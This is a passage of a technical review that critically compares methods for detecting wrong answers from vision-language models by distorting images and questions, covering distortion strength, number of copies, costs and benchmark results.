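The improvement is large, but some individual results are based on very few errors. Qwen-2.5-VL was right on 95% of the VSR questions, so its ROC-AUC of 0.92 depends on how the score ranked five wrong answers. The 112 extra queries per question also take a lot of computation, although most may be unnecessary. On BLINK, eight inputs of each kind gave every model a ROC-AUC within 0.01 of the full result.

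A more basic limitation is that the main image experiments reverse the question, not the picture, so a model can give the correct reversed answer without using the image. It might answer "yes" to "Is the cup on the table?" and "no" to "Is the cup under the table?" simply because cups are usually on tables. FESTA is still good at catching a habit of answering "yes" to everything.

Mirroring the picture and keeping the question is a better test of grounding. The car moves to the other side, so a model that uses the picture should change its answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues tried this with 20 questions about left and right. Mirroring gave a higher ROC-AUC than reversing the text for Qwen-2.5-VL (0.91 versus 0.59) and Phi-4 (0.98 versus 0.92), but a lower one for LLaVA-1.6 (0.57 versus 0.66). Twenty questions are too few to show whether mirroring works better.

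Reversed questions aren't always complementary, either. If the car is directly above the cat, "no" is correct for both left and right, and FESTA would penalise a model for answering correctly. Bhattacharya and colleagues generate the inputs partly by hand, and they expect full automation to be harder for more complex tasks. A model that systematically confuses left and right would also pass both parts of the test while being wrong every time. (Other edits with a known effect on the answer have similar advantages and limits.)

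### Which reading fits which distortion?

An answer can come from a clear view of the event, a borderline view or a language prior. Mild and heavy distortions should affect these cases differently:

| Source of the original answer | Mild distortion | Heavy distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view | rarely changes | often changes |
| Borderline view | often changes | often changes |
| Language prior | rarely changes | rarely changes |

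Mild distortions can therefore identify borderline answers, but they can't separate answers based on a clear view from those based on a language prior. Heavy distortions can identify the answers based on a language prior, but not which of the rest came from a clear view and which were borderline. A score that combines answers from both kinds of distortion without recording which kind produced each answer loses these distinctions.

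How much noise counts as heavy depends on the question. Liao and colleagues combine Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.07 and Poisson noise with a scaling factor of 70. For a mid-grey pixel, the total standard deviation is about 0.11, or 28 of 255 brightness levels. A radiologist could probably still tell whether such an image shows a chest or a knee, so if a model changed its answer to that question, it would be reasonable to read the change as doubt. But the same noise could hide a faint nodule, and a model that stopped reporting the nodule might have been right to rely on the image.

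"Which sport is this?" may be easy to answer from a few large green and white shapes. If so, an answer that stays the same under heavy blur shows only that the question needs little detail. An unchanged answer is evidence that the model didn't use the image only if a person couldn't answer from what is left of it.

An answer can be correct even if it came from a language prior and didn't depend on the image. Without the images, the models that Saxena and colleagues tested in VLM-RobustBench got roughly 41% of the MMBench questions right on average, partly by guessing.

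For finding wrong answers, the evidence so far better supports treating a changed answer as a sign of doubt. On average, wrong MMBench answers changed more often than right ones, even at VLM-RobustBench's strongest distortion settings. Results with Hulu-4B also suggest that VASE can work mainly because wrong answers change more often, although its rationale assumes the opposite.

It is more useful to check separately whether the model used the image, for example by asking the same question with a blank clip. If the model still answers "corner kick", getting the same answer for ten slightly darker copies of the real clip is weak evidence that it recognised the event.

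## How strong should the distortions be, and how many are needed?

Distortion strength is how much a distorted copy differs from the original. The distortion budget is how many distorted copies the model answers questions about. Ten copies of a football clip, each 2% darker, have a low strength and a budget of ten, while a single copy that is 60% darker has a high strength and a budget of one. Strength determines how much the flip rates of two pictures differ, and the budget determines how precisely we can measure that difference.

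The flip formula from the distance argument, $\Phi(-d/s)$, can illustrate both. The table applies it to two pictures, at distances 1 and 0.25 from the decision boundary. The last three columns give the ROC-AUC for telling the near picture from the far one by counting changed answers.

| Noise $s$ | Flip rate at $d=1$ | Flip rate at $d=0.25$ | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
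| 0.1 | about 0% | 0.6% | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% | 0.64 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 31% | 45% | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

With noise of 0.1, usually neither answer changes, and with noise of 2, both often do. Using more copies can partly make up for a badly chosen strength, but about a hundred copies with noise of 2 are needed to match ten with noise of 0.5. A hundred copies with noise of 0.1 still do worse than those ten.

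The best strength depends on the distances. The gap between the flip rates is largest at a noise of about 0.58 for these two pictures, about 0.07 for pictures at distances of 0.05 and 0.1, and about 2.9 for pictures at distances of 2 and 4. Nobody knows these distances for a real model, and any set of questions will contain many different ones, so no single strength is best for every pair of questions. This is a reason to use several strengths at once.

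### Graded or fixed strength?

In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues do use several strengths. They blur five copies of the image with radii of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and raise the temperature of the model that rewords the question from 0.1 to 0.5 in step with the blur. They argue that the resulting inputs differ in difficulty, which reveals uncertainty better than sampling alone. To support their choice of radii, they tested four sets on the 218 MM-Vet questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B:

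| Blur radii | Average radius | Answers classified correctly as right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 | 0.3 | 75.7% |
| 0.6 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 | 0.8 | 74.3% |
| 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2 | 1.0 | 82.1% |
| 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5 | 1.5 | 76.2% |

They conclude that a moderate gap between the radii works best, because a small gap makes the copies too similar and a large one inflates the uncertainty. But the average radius changes with the gap, so either could explain why the third set did best. A better test of grading would have compared the graded set with five copies all blurred at a radius of 1.0. However, blur is not random as noise is, so those five copies would be identical and only the sampling and the rewording would vary.

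The results are also noisy. The best set classified 179 answers correctly and the others 162 to 166. The second set did slightly worse than both the weaker set above it and the stronger ones below it. Results across different rewording temperatures are just as uneven, with the default at 82.1% and the four alternatives between 74.3% and 78.4%. Zhang and colleagues report their main MM-Vet result for the same settings and questions, so some of the default's lead may come from picking the best of several noisy results.

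Huy and colleagues use a single, small strength of distortion in Visual Semantic Entropy, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This is about 8% of the range, close to the 7% in HEDGE. They keep the noise small because the score should describe uncertainty about the original image, and a strongly distorted copy may be too different from it to be informative. They use only one strength because the score, like ordinary entropy, ignores which strength produced each answer.

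The second reason seems to be more of an objection to the score than to graded distortions. A score could weight each answer by how close its input is to the original, as SPUQ does, or record the lowest distortion strength at which the answer changed. That strength would be a rough estimate of the distance to the boundary, which the method is meant to measure.

Huy and colleagues varied the noise strength from 20 to 500 on AOKVQA, the set of general-knowledge image questions. A strength of 20 gave the best ROC-AUC, and stronger noise did slightly worse. This is evidence against strong noise, but they report no results below 20, so the best strength could be lower. Each run apparently used a single strength, so the sweep also doesn't test a graded mixture of strengths.

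The loss was surprisingly slight. If 500 is also a standard deviation on the 0 to 255 scale, and the program clips values outside that range, about 80% of mid-grey pixels become completely black or white. The loss may be slight because noise averages out over neighbouring pixels, so large shapes survive. It may also be slight because much of the score's information comes from sampling the answers at a temperature of 1, which happens at every noise level. Huy and colleagues found that temperatures of 0.8 to 1.0 worked best and that lower ones made the answers less varied.

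Where the noise falls also matters. Huy and colleagues used an image-segmentation model to find the objects mentioned in each question and its answers, then added noise only inside or only outside those regions. The ROC-AUC was 0.791 for noise inside, 0.752 for noise outside and 0.783 for noise everywhere. They take this as evidence that the score reflects ambiguity in the relevant objects. But 0.783 matches their result for Qwen2.5-VL, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.711 without noise. If they used the same model here, noise outside the relevant objects still improved the ROC-AUC by more than half as much as noise everywhere did.

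Labels such as "small" and "heavy" are not comparable between studies. Huy and colleagues also tried what they call a small blur, with a radius of 1% of the image size, which is 10 pixels for an image 1,000 pixels wide. The heaviest blur in VL-Uncertainty has a radius of 1.4, presumably also in pixels. So neither study shows whether graded strengths are better than a fixed one. Until someone compares the two directly, a fixed, modest strength has the advantage of making a changed answer easier to interpret.

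### Changes that the model doesn't notice

A distortion can also be too weak for the model to detect. In research on human vision, the just noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can detect. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, applied the same definition to vision-language models. To measure this threshold, they built a dataset of about 489,000 pictures from 21,598 originals, with changes that include ordinary distortions, inserted content and spatial changes in 3D scenes. On simple comparisons, leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did much worse than people.

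In a pilot experiment, Chen and colleagues showed 16 open models 50 pictures, each at 50 levels of contrast, and measured how often the models' responses varied within a range of levels. Starting from level 10, people noticed a change after about 2.3 levels. But the responses of nine models didn't vary between levels 10 and 20, and those of three didn't vary in any of the six ranges tested.

Results for other models varied a lot, with no clear relation to model size. Between levels 10 and 20, the rate of variation was 0.92 for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, 0 for the 7-billion version and 0.01 for the 72-billion version. Some responses were contradictory or meaningless, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean sharp vision. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs to reduce this effect. The models date from August 2024 to January 2025, so newer ones may have quite different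 thresholds.

If a model can't distinguish ten distorted copies from the original, asking about them is much like asking about the original ten times. Any spread in the answers then comes from sampling rather than from the distortion. Chen and colleagues also found that some vision encoders, the parts of these models that process the picture, produced similar representations at different contrast levels. A distortion that looks obvious to a person may therefore have little effect on such an encoder.

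A model may detect that the pitch is darker and still correctly answer "corner kick", so a noticeable change isn't necessarily a useful one. The threshold is therefore at most a rough lower limit on strength, and it has to be measured for each model and type of distortion. A simpler check, which doesn't require access to the encoder, is to compare how often the answer changes across distorted copies with how often it changes across repeated samples from the original. If the rates are the same, either the distortion is too weak or the model's answers are robust to it, and trying a somewhat stronger distortion can help to tell which.

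### How many copies?

HEDGE has the longest sweep over the number of copies. Gautam and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL 451 radiology questions. For each $n$ from 1 to 10, and for 15, 20, 25 and 30, they sampled $n$ answers to the original image and $n$ to distorted copies.

At $n=1$, SE was at chance, for the reason given earlier. RadFlag reached an ROC-AUC of 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the prompt and the clustering method, and VASE reached 0.59 to 0.75. VASE works with so few answers because it can compare the model's answer to the clean input with its answer to the distorted copy. If only the clusters of these two answers count, the score is 0 when they agree and 0.19 when they don't, so it is a yes-or-no test. The ROC-AUC of such a test is 0.5 plus half the difference between the disagreement rates for wrong and right baseline answers. On this reading, an ROC-AUC of 0.75 means the two answers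 disagreed 50 percentage points more often when the baseline answer was wrong than when it was right.

The benefit of a larger $n$ depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for a minimal label, VASE with embedding clusters stayed at about 0.75 from $n=1$ to $n=30$, while SE rose from 0.50 to 0.79. With the default prompt, VASE rose from 0.65 to 0.73 at $n=10$ and 0.74 at $n=30$. Gautam and colleagues recommend an $n$ of 10 to 15 because larger values typically added no more than 0.01 to 0.02, which they think may be sampling noise. There were a few exceptions, such as RadFlag with minimal labels and NLI clusters, which rose from 0.75 at $n=10$ to 0.79 at $n=30$.

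In VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues ran the same kind of sweep from 1 to 10 with a model fine-tuned on football clips:

| Task, clusters and score | $n=1$ | $n=3$ | $n=5$ | $n=8$ | $n=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events, embedding, SE | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.554 | 0.513 |
| Events, embedding, VASE | 0.569 | 0.617 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.654 |
| Events, NLI, VASE | 0.538 | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
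| Questions, embedding, SE | 0.500 | 0.509 | 0.521 | 0.520 | 0.524 |
| Questions, embedding, VASE | 0.537 | 0.594 | 0.612 | 0.610 | 0.623 |
| Questions, NLI, VASE | 0.546 | 0.593 | 0.607 | 0.627 | 0.631 |

SE stayed close to chance throughout, while VASE improved. With embedding clusters, most of the improvement came by $n=5$. The peak of 0.671 for events at $n=8$ may be random variation, because a ROC-AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.015 with 567 wrong and 893 right answers, and the best result with NLI clusters was at $n=10$.

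The sweep is mainly evidence about the number of distorted copies, not their strength. Every copy combines changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue with noise, and its settings come from the same ranges whatever the budget, so a typical copy is no stronger at $n=10$ than at $n=1$. Only the most extreme copy becomes stronger; the largest brightness change averages 0.10 with one copy and 0.18 with ten. Gautam and colleagues suggest that VASE needs several copies because single distortions are often too weak, and that the different types must be combined to test the model properly, but even a single copy in the sweep already combines them all.

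In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues recommend about five distorted samples. On the video questions of MSRVTT-QA, the ROC-AUC was 0.506 with two samples, 0.542 with three, 0.554 with five, 0.551 with eight and 0.549 with ten. They attribute the decline after five to overestimated uncertainty from too many samples. But a difference of 0.005 is probably too small to need an explanation, and more samples from the same distribution shouldn't make the ranking worse on average. Because they distort the inputs progressively from weak to strong, using more samples may also have changed the mix of strengths.

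Another result from the same benchmark suggests that these figures may be noisy. Zhang and colleagues normally pair weakly distorted videos with weakly altered questions, and strongly distorted videos with strongly altered ones, which gave the ROC-AUC of 0.554. When they paired them at random, it fell to 0.511, slightly below the 0.516 they report with no distortion at all. Yet altering only the question or only the video had improved on 0.516. Random pairing might really be harmful, but noise seems at least as likely an explanation.

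For Visual Semantic Entropy, Huy and colleagues found the largest gains when they increased the number of copies from 5 to about 15–20, with little improvement after that. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 copies, perhaps because the studies used different models, questions and scores.

The curves flatten partly because each additional copy reduces the sampling error by less than the one before. If a distortion flips the answer 30% of the time, an estimate of that rate from ten copies has a standard error of 14 percentage points. With thirty copies the standard error is 8 points, so tripling the number of copies removes less than half the error. Once the estimates are precise enough, the ROC-AUC is limited by how much the true flip rates of right and wrong answers overlap, which more copies can't change.

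Enough distorted copies to rank many questions by uncertainty may still be too few to estimate the uncertainty of a single question precisely. If the model gives the same answer for all ten distorted copies of a clip as for the original, the true flip rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With thirty unchanged answers, the limit is 10%.

### More copies also mean more answers

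Neither HEDGE sweep isolates the effect of distortion, because each additional distorted copy comes with an additional clean answer. This is why SE and RadFlag also improve in HEDGE. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge this coupling in both papers, and in HEDGE they call for experiments that vary the number of samples and the strength of the distortions separately.

The published figures allow a partial correction. SE from 20 clean answers and VASE from 10 clean and 10 distorted-copy answers use the same number of high-temperature answers. Averaging the HEDGE results over the four prompts and both clustering methods gives:

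| High-temperature answers | SE, all from the original | VASE, half from distorted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

On these radiology questions, distorted copies seem to help when there are only two answers, but ordinary sampling does about as well when there are ten or more.

On the football data, by contrast, VASE beat SE when both used ten answers. For event labels with embedding clusters, SE had a ROC-AUC of 0.513 from ten clean answers, while VASE reached 0.662 from five clean answers and five from distorted copies. For the open-ended questions, SE had 0.524 and VASE 0.612. Extra clean answers barely helped SE here, so the number of answers is unlikely to explain VASE's lead. But the two methods differ in how they compute the score as well as in their input, so these comparisons don't show how much of the lead comes from the distortion.

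Huy and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of noise. They compared ten answers sampled from the original image with ten sampled from noisy copies, using the same score for both. Besides the gains for semantic entropy described earlier, noise raised the ROC-AUC of their own prototype score by 0.033 to 0.072 and that of a score based on pairwise similarity by 0.010 to 0.095. This is good evidence that mild noise helps beyond sampling alone on everyday image questions. However, they tested only one noise strength and one number of answers, so the results don't show how the benefit changes with either.

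A full experiment would vary strength and number separately. For each question, one could sample a baseline answer, ten clean answers to reuse in every comparison, and twenty further answers at each of four distortion strengths, including zero. Subsets of these answers could then be used to test smaller numbers. If going from five to twenty answers improves the uncertainty estimate as much at zero strength as at the others, the benefit comes from sampling. If the improvement is larger with distortion, the distorted copies contribute something that repeated sampling doesn't.

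The experiment would have to use the same score at every strength and choose the score's clustering threshold on separate questions. Drawing many random subsets would also show whether a difference of 0.01 is more than noise. The experiment would need 91 answers per question, or about 41,000 for the 451 radiology questions, compared with about 27,500 in HEDGE's largest setting.

None of these studies reports comparing twenty answers from a single distorted copy with one answer from each of twenty copies. This comparison would isolate the effect of the variety of the copies, because the distortion strength and the number of answers would be the same.

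### Running costs

The method needs computation both to get the answers and to group them by meaning. In VideoHEDGE, Gautam and colleagues measured the grouping step. With nine distortions, NLI clustering took more than 1,000 seconds and 3.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while embedding clustering took between 12 and 135 seconds across the settings tested. They conclude that embeddings are the only practical choice for large budgets.

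They describe the embedding times as "per-sample runtimes", but the times probably don't refer to a single clip. Clustering the 19 answers for one clip takes 342 runs of the NLI model. At 1,000 seconds per clip, each run would take about three seconds, which is very slow for comparing two short texts. If the time covers all 1,460 questions of one task, each clip took about 0.7 seconds, at about 500 comparisons per second. That fits better with Huy and colleagues' measurements of 0.34 seconds to aggregate the answers for semantic entropy and 0.24 seconds for their own score.

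If so, NLI clustering is a burden for researchers who repeat a benchmark under dozens of settings, but not for someone checking one answer. Huy and colleagues say that aggregation takes negligible time and that sampling from the vision-language model takes most of the time.

Sampling answers from distorted copies can also take more computation than sampling from the clean input. When a model samples ten answers to the same clip and question, it can process the input once and reuse the result, but it has to process each distorted clip separately. For a two-word answer such as "corner kick", most of the computation usually goes into processing the clip. Twenty clean answers may therefore take less computation than ten clean answers and ten from distorted copies. On HEDGE's radiology questions, the twenty clean answers would also have detected errors about as well, but on the football clips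 they would have been of little use.

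## How well does the method find wrong answers about still images?

Distorted copies are worth the extra computation only if they help find wrong answers better than plain resampling does. For example, a ROC-AUC of 0.75 with distorted copies is no improvement if semantic entropy (SE) also reaches 0.75 with the same number of answers to the undistorted picture.

### VL-Uncertainty and a later check

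In VL-Uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. They used two sets of free-form questions, MM-Vet (218 questions) and LLaVA-Bench (60), and two sets of multiple-choice questions, MMMU at college level and ScienceQA at school level. An answer counted as a hallucination if it didn't match the benchmark's reference answer. They compared their score with semantic entropy and with GAVIE, a method in which a second vision-language model grades the answer. The table shows the share of answers that each method correctly classified as right or wrong, averaged over the ten models:

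| Questions | GAVIE | SE | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 33.8% | 65.3% | 71.8% |
| LLaVA-Bench | 30.0% | 62.3% | 72.0% |
| MMMU | 43.7% | 53.6% | 57.9% |
| ScienceQA | 70.6% | 72.8% | 75.4% |

VL-Uncertainty had the highest accuracy in all 40 combinations of model and question set. But accuracy was measured at a fixed threshold, so it depends partly on how many answers a method flags as wrong. If 80 of 100 answers are wrong, flagging 70 of the 100 at random classifies 62 correctly on average, and flagging 90 classifies 74 correctly. Blurring pictures and rewording questions tends to make the answers vary more, which leads to more flags. Where most answers are wrong, the extra flags alone would raise the accuracy.

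Some of the models probably got most answers wrong. GAVIE classified only 23% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's MM-Vet answers correctly, most likely because it accepted nearly every answer and about three-quarters of them were wrong. If so, flagging every answer would have classified about 77% correctly, compared with 72% for semantic entropy and 82% for VL-Uncertainty. Flagging more answers can't explain the gains for InternVL2-8B and InternVL2-26B on ScienceQA, where most answers were probably right, but those gains were less than one point.

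The result for LLaVA-1.5-7B also depended heavily on which language model reworded the questions. Zhang and colleagues tried four sizes of Qwen2.5. Accuracy was 51% with the 0.5-billion-parameter version, 69% with 1.5 billion, 82% with 3 billion and 73% with 7 billion. They suggest that the smaller models can't reword complex questions properly and that the largest adds unnecessary details. With the largest, VL-Uncertainty beat semantic entropy by only about one point.

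In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same experiment. They used the same four benchmarks and five of the ten models. They added questions that call for longer answers, and newer models from the Qwen and InternVL families, which brought the total to twelve models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers for each of the two methods and used a small calibration set to choose a threshold for each combination of model and method.

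VL-Uncertainty and semantic entropy then performed equally well, each with an average ROC-AUC of 0.71 and 67.0% of answers classified correctly. The fixed threshold may therefore explain much of VL-Uncertainty's original lead, but the studies also differ in the number of answers and other settings. Seifi and colleagues conclude that distorting the input doesn't consistently improve on plain sampling. They developed neither method, although one of them, Yarin Gal, also worked on semantic entropy.

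In Uncertainty-o, Zhang and colleagues report ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They again distorted pictures and questions together:

| Model and task | SE | Uncertainty-o |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL, LLaVA-Bench | 0.658 | 0.680 |
| InternVL, MM-Vet | 0.606 | 0.635 |
| InternVL, image captions | 0.601 | 0.655 |
| GPT-4o, MM-Vet | 0.528 | 0.561 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 0.524 | 0.590 |

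The gains are all in the same direction, but some of the question sets are small. If half the answers are wrong, a ROC-AUC of this size has a standard error of about 0.07 on LLaVA-Bench and 0.04 on MM-Vet. The result for GPT-4o is also not much better than chance, which matters because the method should be most useful for commercial models whose internals outsiders can't examine.

### Radiology and endoscopy

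In HEDGE, Gautam and colleagues tested two models with 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and Qwen2.5-VL, and one with 4 billion, MedGemma. They asked 451 questions about radiology scans from VQA-RAD and 500 about endoscopy pictures from KvasirVQA-x1. A larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared each answer with the reference and labelled it supported or hallucinated. They didn't have experts or a second model check these labels, and they acknowledge that a single judge may be biased.

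For each question, they sampled ten answers to the original picture and ten to distorted copies. They repeated this with four prompts that asked for answers of different lengths, and clustered the answers in four ways: with an NLI model or with embeddings, each with and without the question text. Averaged over these 16 settings, the ROC-AUCs were:

| Model | VQA-RAD, SE | VQA-RAD, VASE | KvasirVQA-x1, SE | KvasirVQA-x1, VASE |
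|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 0.723 | 0.717 | 0.726 | 0.725 |
| MedGemma | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.624 | 0.645 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.718 | 0.722 | 0.820 | 0.844 |

The best result was 0.891, for VASE with Qwen2.5-VL on the endoscopy pictures. In the same setting, SE reached 0.876 from the original pictures alone. Gautam and colleagues treat differences of 0.01 to 0.02 as possible sampling noise. The 0.891 is also the highest of 288 published values, so luck probably contributed to it, and it depends on the tuned embedding threshold. With NLI clusters and the same prompt, VASE reached 0.877 and SE reached 0.866. Across all models, datasets and settings, VASE beat SE by an average of 0.010 with NLI clusters and 0.015 with embeddings.

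Even this small lead may not come from the distortion, because VASE used twice as many high-temperature answers as semantic entropy. The same problem affects a comparison by Seifi and colleagues, in which VASE had an average ROC-AUC of 0.71, while semantic entropy had 0.68 with five samples and 0.71 with ten. They list VASE as needing as much computation as semantic entropy with five samples, but VASE needs answers to both the original and the noisy picture. If they sampled five answers for each picture, the fair comparison is with semantic entropy with ten samples, over which VASE has no advantage.

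In HEDGE, VASE helped with MedGemma on both datasets but not with LLaVA-Med. In one setting on VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med had a ROC-AUC of 0.753 with SE and 0.725 with VASE. The original VASE study found an improvement for the same model on VQA-RAD, but it used only 200 open-ended questions and labelled the answers differently. LLaVA-Med's central crop may partly explain why VASE did not help in HEDGE, because HEDGE's shifts can move the relevant detail outside the crop.

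MedGemma's results on the endoscopy pictures were poor throughout. When the prompt asked for a minimal label, all three scores were between 0.52 and 0.57 with NLI clusters. Gautam and colleagues attribute the differences between models partly to how much visual detail each one keeps. MedGemma compresses every picture into 256 tokens, while Qwen2.5-VL uses more tokens for larger pictures. This is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training, and Qwen2.5-VL had no clear advantage over LLaVA-Med on VQA-RAD. Each ROC-AUC also depends on the model's own mistakes, which may be easier to detect for one model than for another.

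The choice of prompt often mattered more than the distortion. For Qwen2.5-VL on the endoscopy pictures, SE averaged 0.76 with a prompt for minimal labels and 0.87 with one for a concise answer. Some of this difference may arise because the model makes different mistakes under different prompts, but the difference is still several times larger than VASE's average lead of 0.02 for the same model and pictures.

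### Distorting only the picture

The strongest evidence for distorting pictures comes from Visual Semantic Entropy, which adds mild noise to the picture and leaves the question unchanged. Huy and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the newest being Qwen3-VL from late 2025. Only the general-knowledge questions of AOKVQA were put to all five. OKVQA also requires outside knowledge. The other two additions to MM-Vet are deliberately misleading: in VILP, the question suggests an answer that the picture contradicts, and the pictures in VLM-are-biased invite the model to answer from memory. Average ROC-AUCs were:

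| Questions | Number of questions | Number of models | SE | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOKVQA | 1,145 | 5 | 0.715 | 0.775 |
| OKVQA | 5,046 | 4 | 0.734 | 0.758 |
| MM-Vet | 218 | 2 | 0.719 | 0.780 |
| VILP | 900 | 2 | 0.598 | 0.658 |
| VLM-are-biased | 458 | 2 | 0.714 | 0.801 |

Both methods sampled ten answers, so the number of answers can't explain the difference. Most of the gain on AOKVQA came from the noise, not the new score.

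The gains were uneven, however. On OKVQA, Visual Semantic Entropy scored only 0.009 to 0.012 higher than SE for three of the four models. It scored 0.064 higher for the fourth, LLaVA-NeXT, but the average entropy of that model's next-token probabilities did nearly as well (0.729 against 0.749) without requiring the model to generate extra answers.

Huy and colleagues also investigated why resampling can miss wrong answers. They took wrong answers to the misleading VILP pictures and measured how definite the model's internal representation of each picture was. To do this, they converted each visual token's representation into a probability distribution over the model's vocabulary and averaged the entropies of these distributions. They then compared the fifth of cases with the lowest average entropy, which they call visually confident, with the fifth that had the highest. Resampling gave high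 semantic entropy only when the representation was indefinite. Adding noise to the pictures raised semantic entropy for the visually confident cases too.

When the test was repeated with two models and two sets of questions, entropy rose by an average of 0.075 to 0.163, and the increase was statistically significant in three of the four combinations. But the test covered only wrong answers, and if noise makes right answers vary just as much, the extra entropy doesn't help to tell them apart. That may have happened with Gemma3 on VILP, where noise raised the entropy of visually confident wrong answers by 0.094, yet the ROC-AUC was 0.660 with SE and 0.665 with Visual Semantic Entropy. The ROC-AUC for Qwen2.5-VL rose more, from 0.535 to 0.650.

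### Does rewording the question help?

In VL-Uncertainty's own test, blurring the picture and rewording the question worked better together than either did alone. Huy and colleagues found the opposite. On AOKVQA, VL-Uncertainty averaged 0.715 over the five models, the same as SE, while C&U, which only rewords the question and checks whether the answers agree, averaged 0.700. On MM-Vet, where Zhang and colleagues had reported an improvement, VL-Uncertainty did worse than SE for both models (0.659 against 0.716, and 0.693 against 0.722).

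The most direct comparison uses ordinary semantic entropy for both kinds of distortion, with the same models and questions:

| Model (AOKVQA) | Clean picture | Noisy picture, same question | Blurred picture, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.761 | 0.756 |
| Gemma3 | 0.732 | 0.775 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.706 |

Noise alone did better for all three, by a large margin for two. The last column also differs in using blur, but blur is unlikely to explain the result for Gemma3. When Huy and colleagues replaced noise with mild blur in their own method, Gemma3's ROC-AUC rose slightly, from 0.778 to 0.782. So the rewording probably worsens Gemma3's result, unless the graded blur or other settings are responsible.

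This fits the earlier finding that answer clusters follow the wording more closely than the noise. A reworded question may lead the model to give more or less detail, or to interpret the question slightly differently. These changes can split the answers into more clusters even if the model reads the picture correctly. For three of the four models, though, the gap between text and image purity was smaller for VILP's misleading pictures than for its easy ones, so the picture had relatively more influence where it was harder to interpret.

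The type of image distortion mattered less than the way the answers were compared. Huy and colleagues tried several of each on AOKVQA:

| Choice | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (default) | 0.783 | 0.778 |
| Small rotation, shift, scaling and shear | 0.759 | 0.742 |
| Colour changes | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Hiding patches of the picture | 0.793 | 0.783 |
| Noise, answers compared by embeddings | 0.685 | 0.657 |

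The paper tests several strengths of patch hiding and reports only the best result, so patch hiding's small lead over noise may not be real. But replacing the NLI model with sentence embeddings lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.10 and 0.12, more than adding noise had raised it over the clean picture with the same score. A weaker way of comparing answers could therefore cancel all the benefit of distorting the picture.

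### Poor photographs and unclear questions

Knowing why an answer is uncertain can help a user fix the problem, for example by retaking a blurred photograph or rephrasing an ambiguous question. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well uncertainty scores respond to these kinds of problems. It used photographs and questions from blind people in the VizWiz dataset, for which crowd workers had recorded why human answers disagreed. After three experts removed unclear cases, there were 150 clean cases, 150 with poor photographs, 150 with invalid or subjective questions, and 122 in which the photograph didn't determine the answer, mostly because it was unclear which object the question meant.

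The benchmark measures whether a score is higher for problem cases than for clean ones, not whether it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. A model can answer a question about a poor photograph correctly and should still, arguably, be less certain. Its ROC-AUCs therefore aren't comparable with those above. For VL-Uncertainty and for semantic entropy with the same sampling settings, they were:

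| Model and score | Poor photograph | Unclear question | Photograph doesn't settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SE | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, SE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, VL-Uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

VL-Uncertainty did no better than semantic entropy. Each value is uncertain by about 0.04 to 0.07 either way, so the small differences for Qwen2.5-VL may be due to chance. With the main experiment's sampling settings, semantic entropy did much better, reaching 0.85 for poor photographs with Qwen2.5-VL and 0.81 with Gemini. These settings therefore mattered more than the distortion.

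The blur-based method performed at chance on poor photographs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, possibly because the model often refused to answer. It refused for 51% of the poor photographs and 1% of the clean ones. If it also refuses for every blurred copy of a photograph, all the answers form one cluster and the score is zero, the same as for a confident answer to a clear picture.

Refusals can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is, because they tend to differ in length from ordinary answers. Gemma 4 12B refused 71% of the time for poor photographs, and answer length alone separated these photographs from clean ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 0.78 and 0.67. When Wang and colleagues controlled for length, the ROC-AUC of the best sampling-based score fell to 0.67 for Gemma and 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recommend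 comparing uncertainty scores with answer length, which few other studies of distorted inputs have done.

Wang and colleagues also added known types of problem to clean cases and checked whether three sampling-based scores rose more often than resampling alone would explain. The scores did so in 117 of 168 settings with distorted pictures (70%), 61 of 120 with altered questions (51%) and 16 of 40 where the picture and question didn't match (40%). The last result may partly reflect badly made test cases, since GPT-4o wrote many of the mismatched questions and nobody checked them. When Wang and colleagues instead edited questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects definitely fitted the description, uncertainty rose clearly more often than after a harmless edit.

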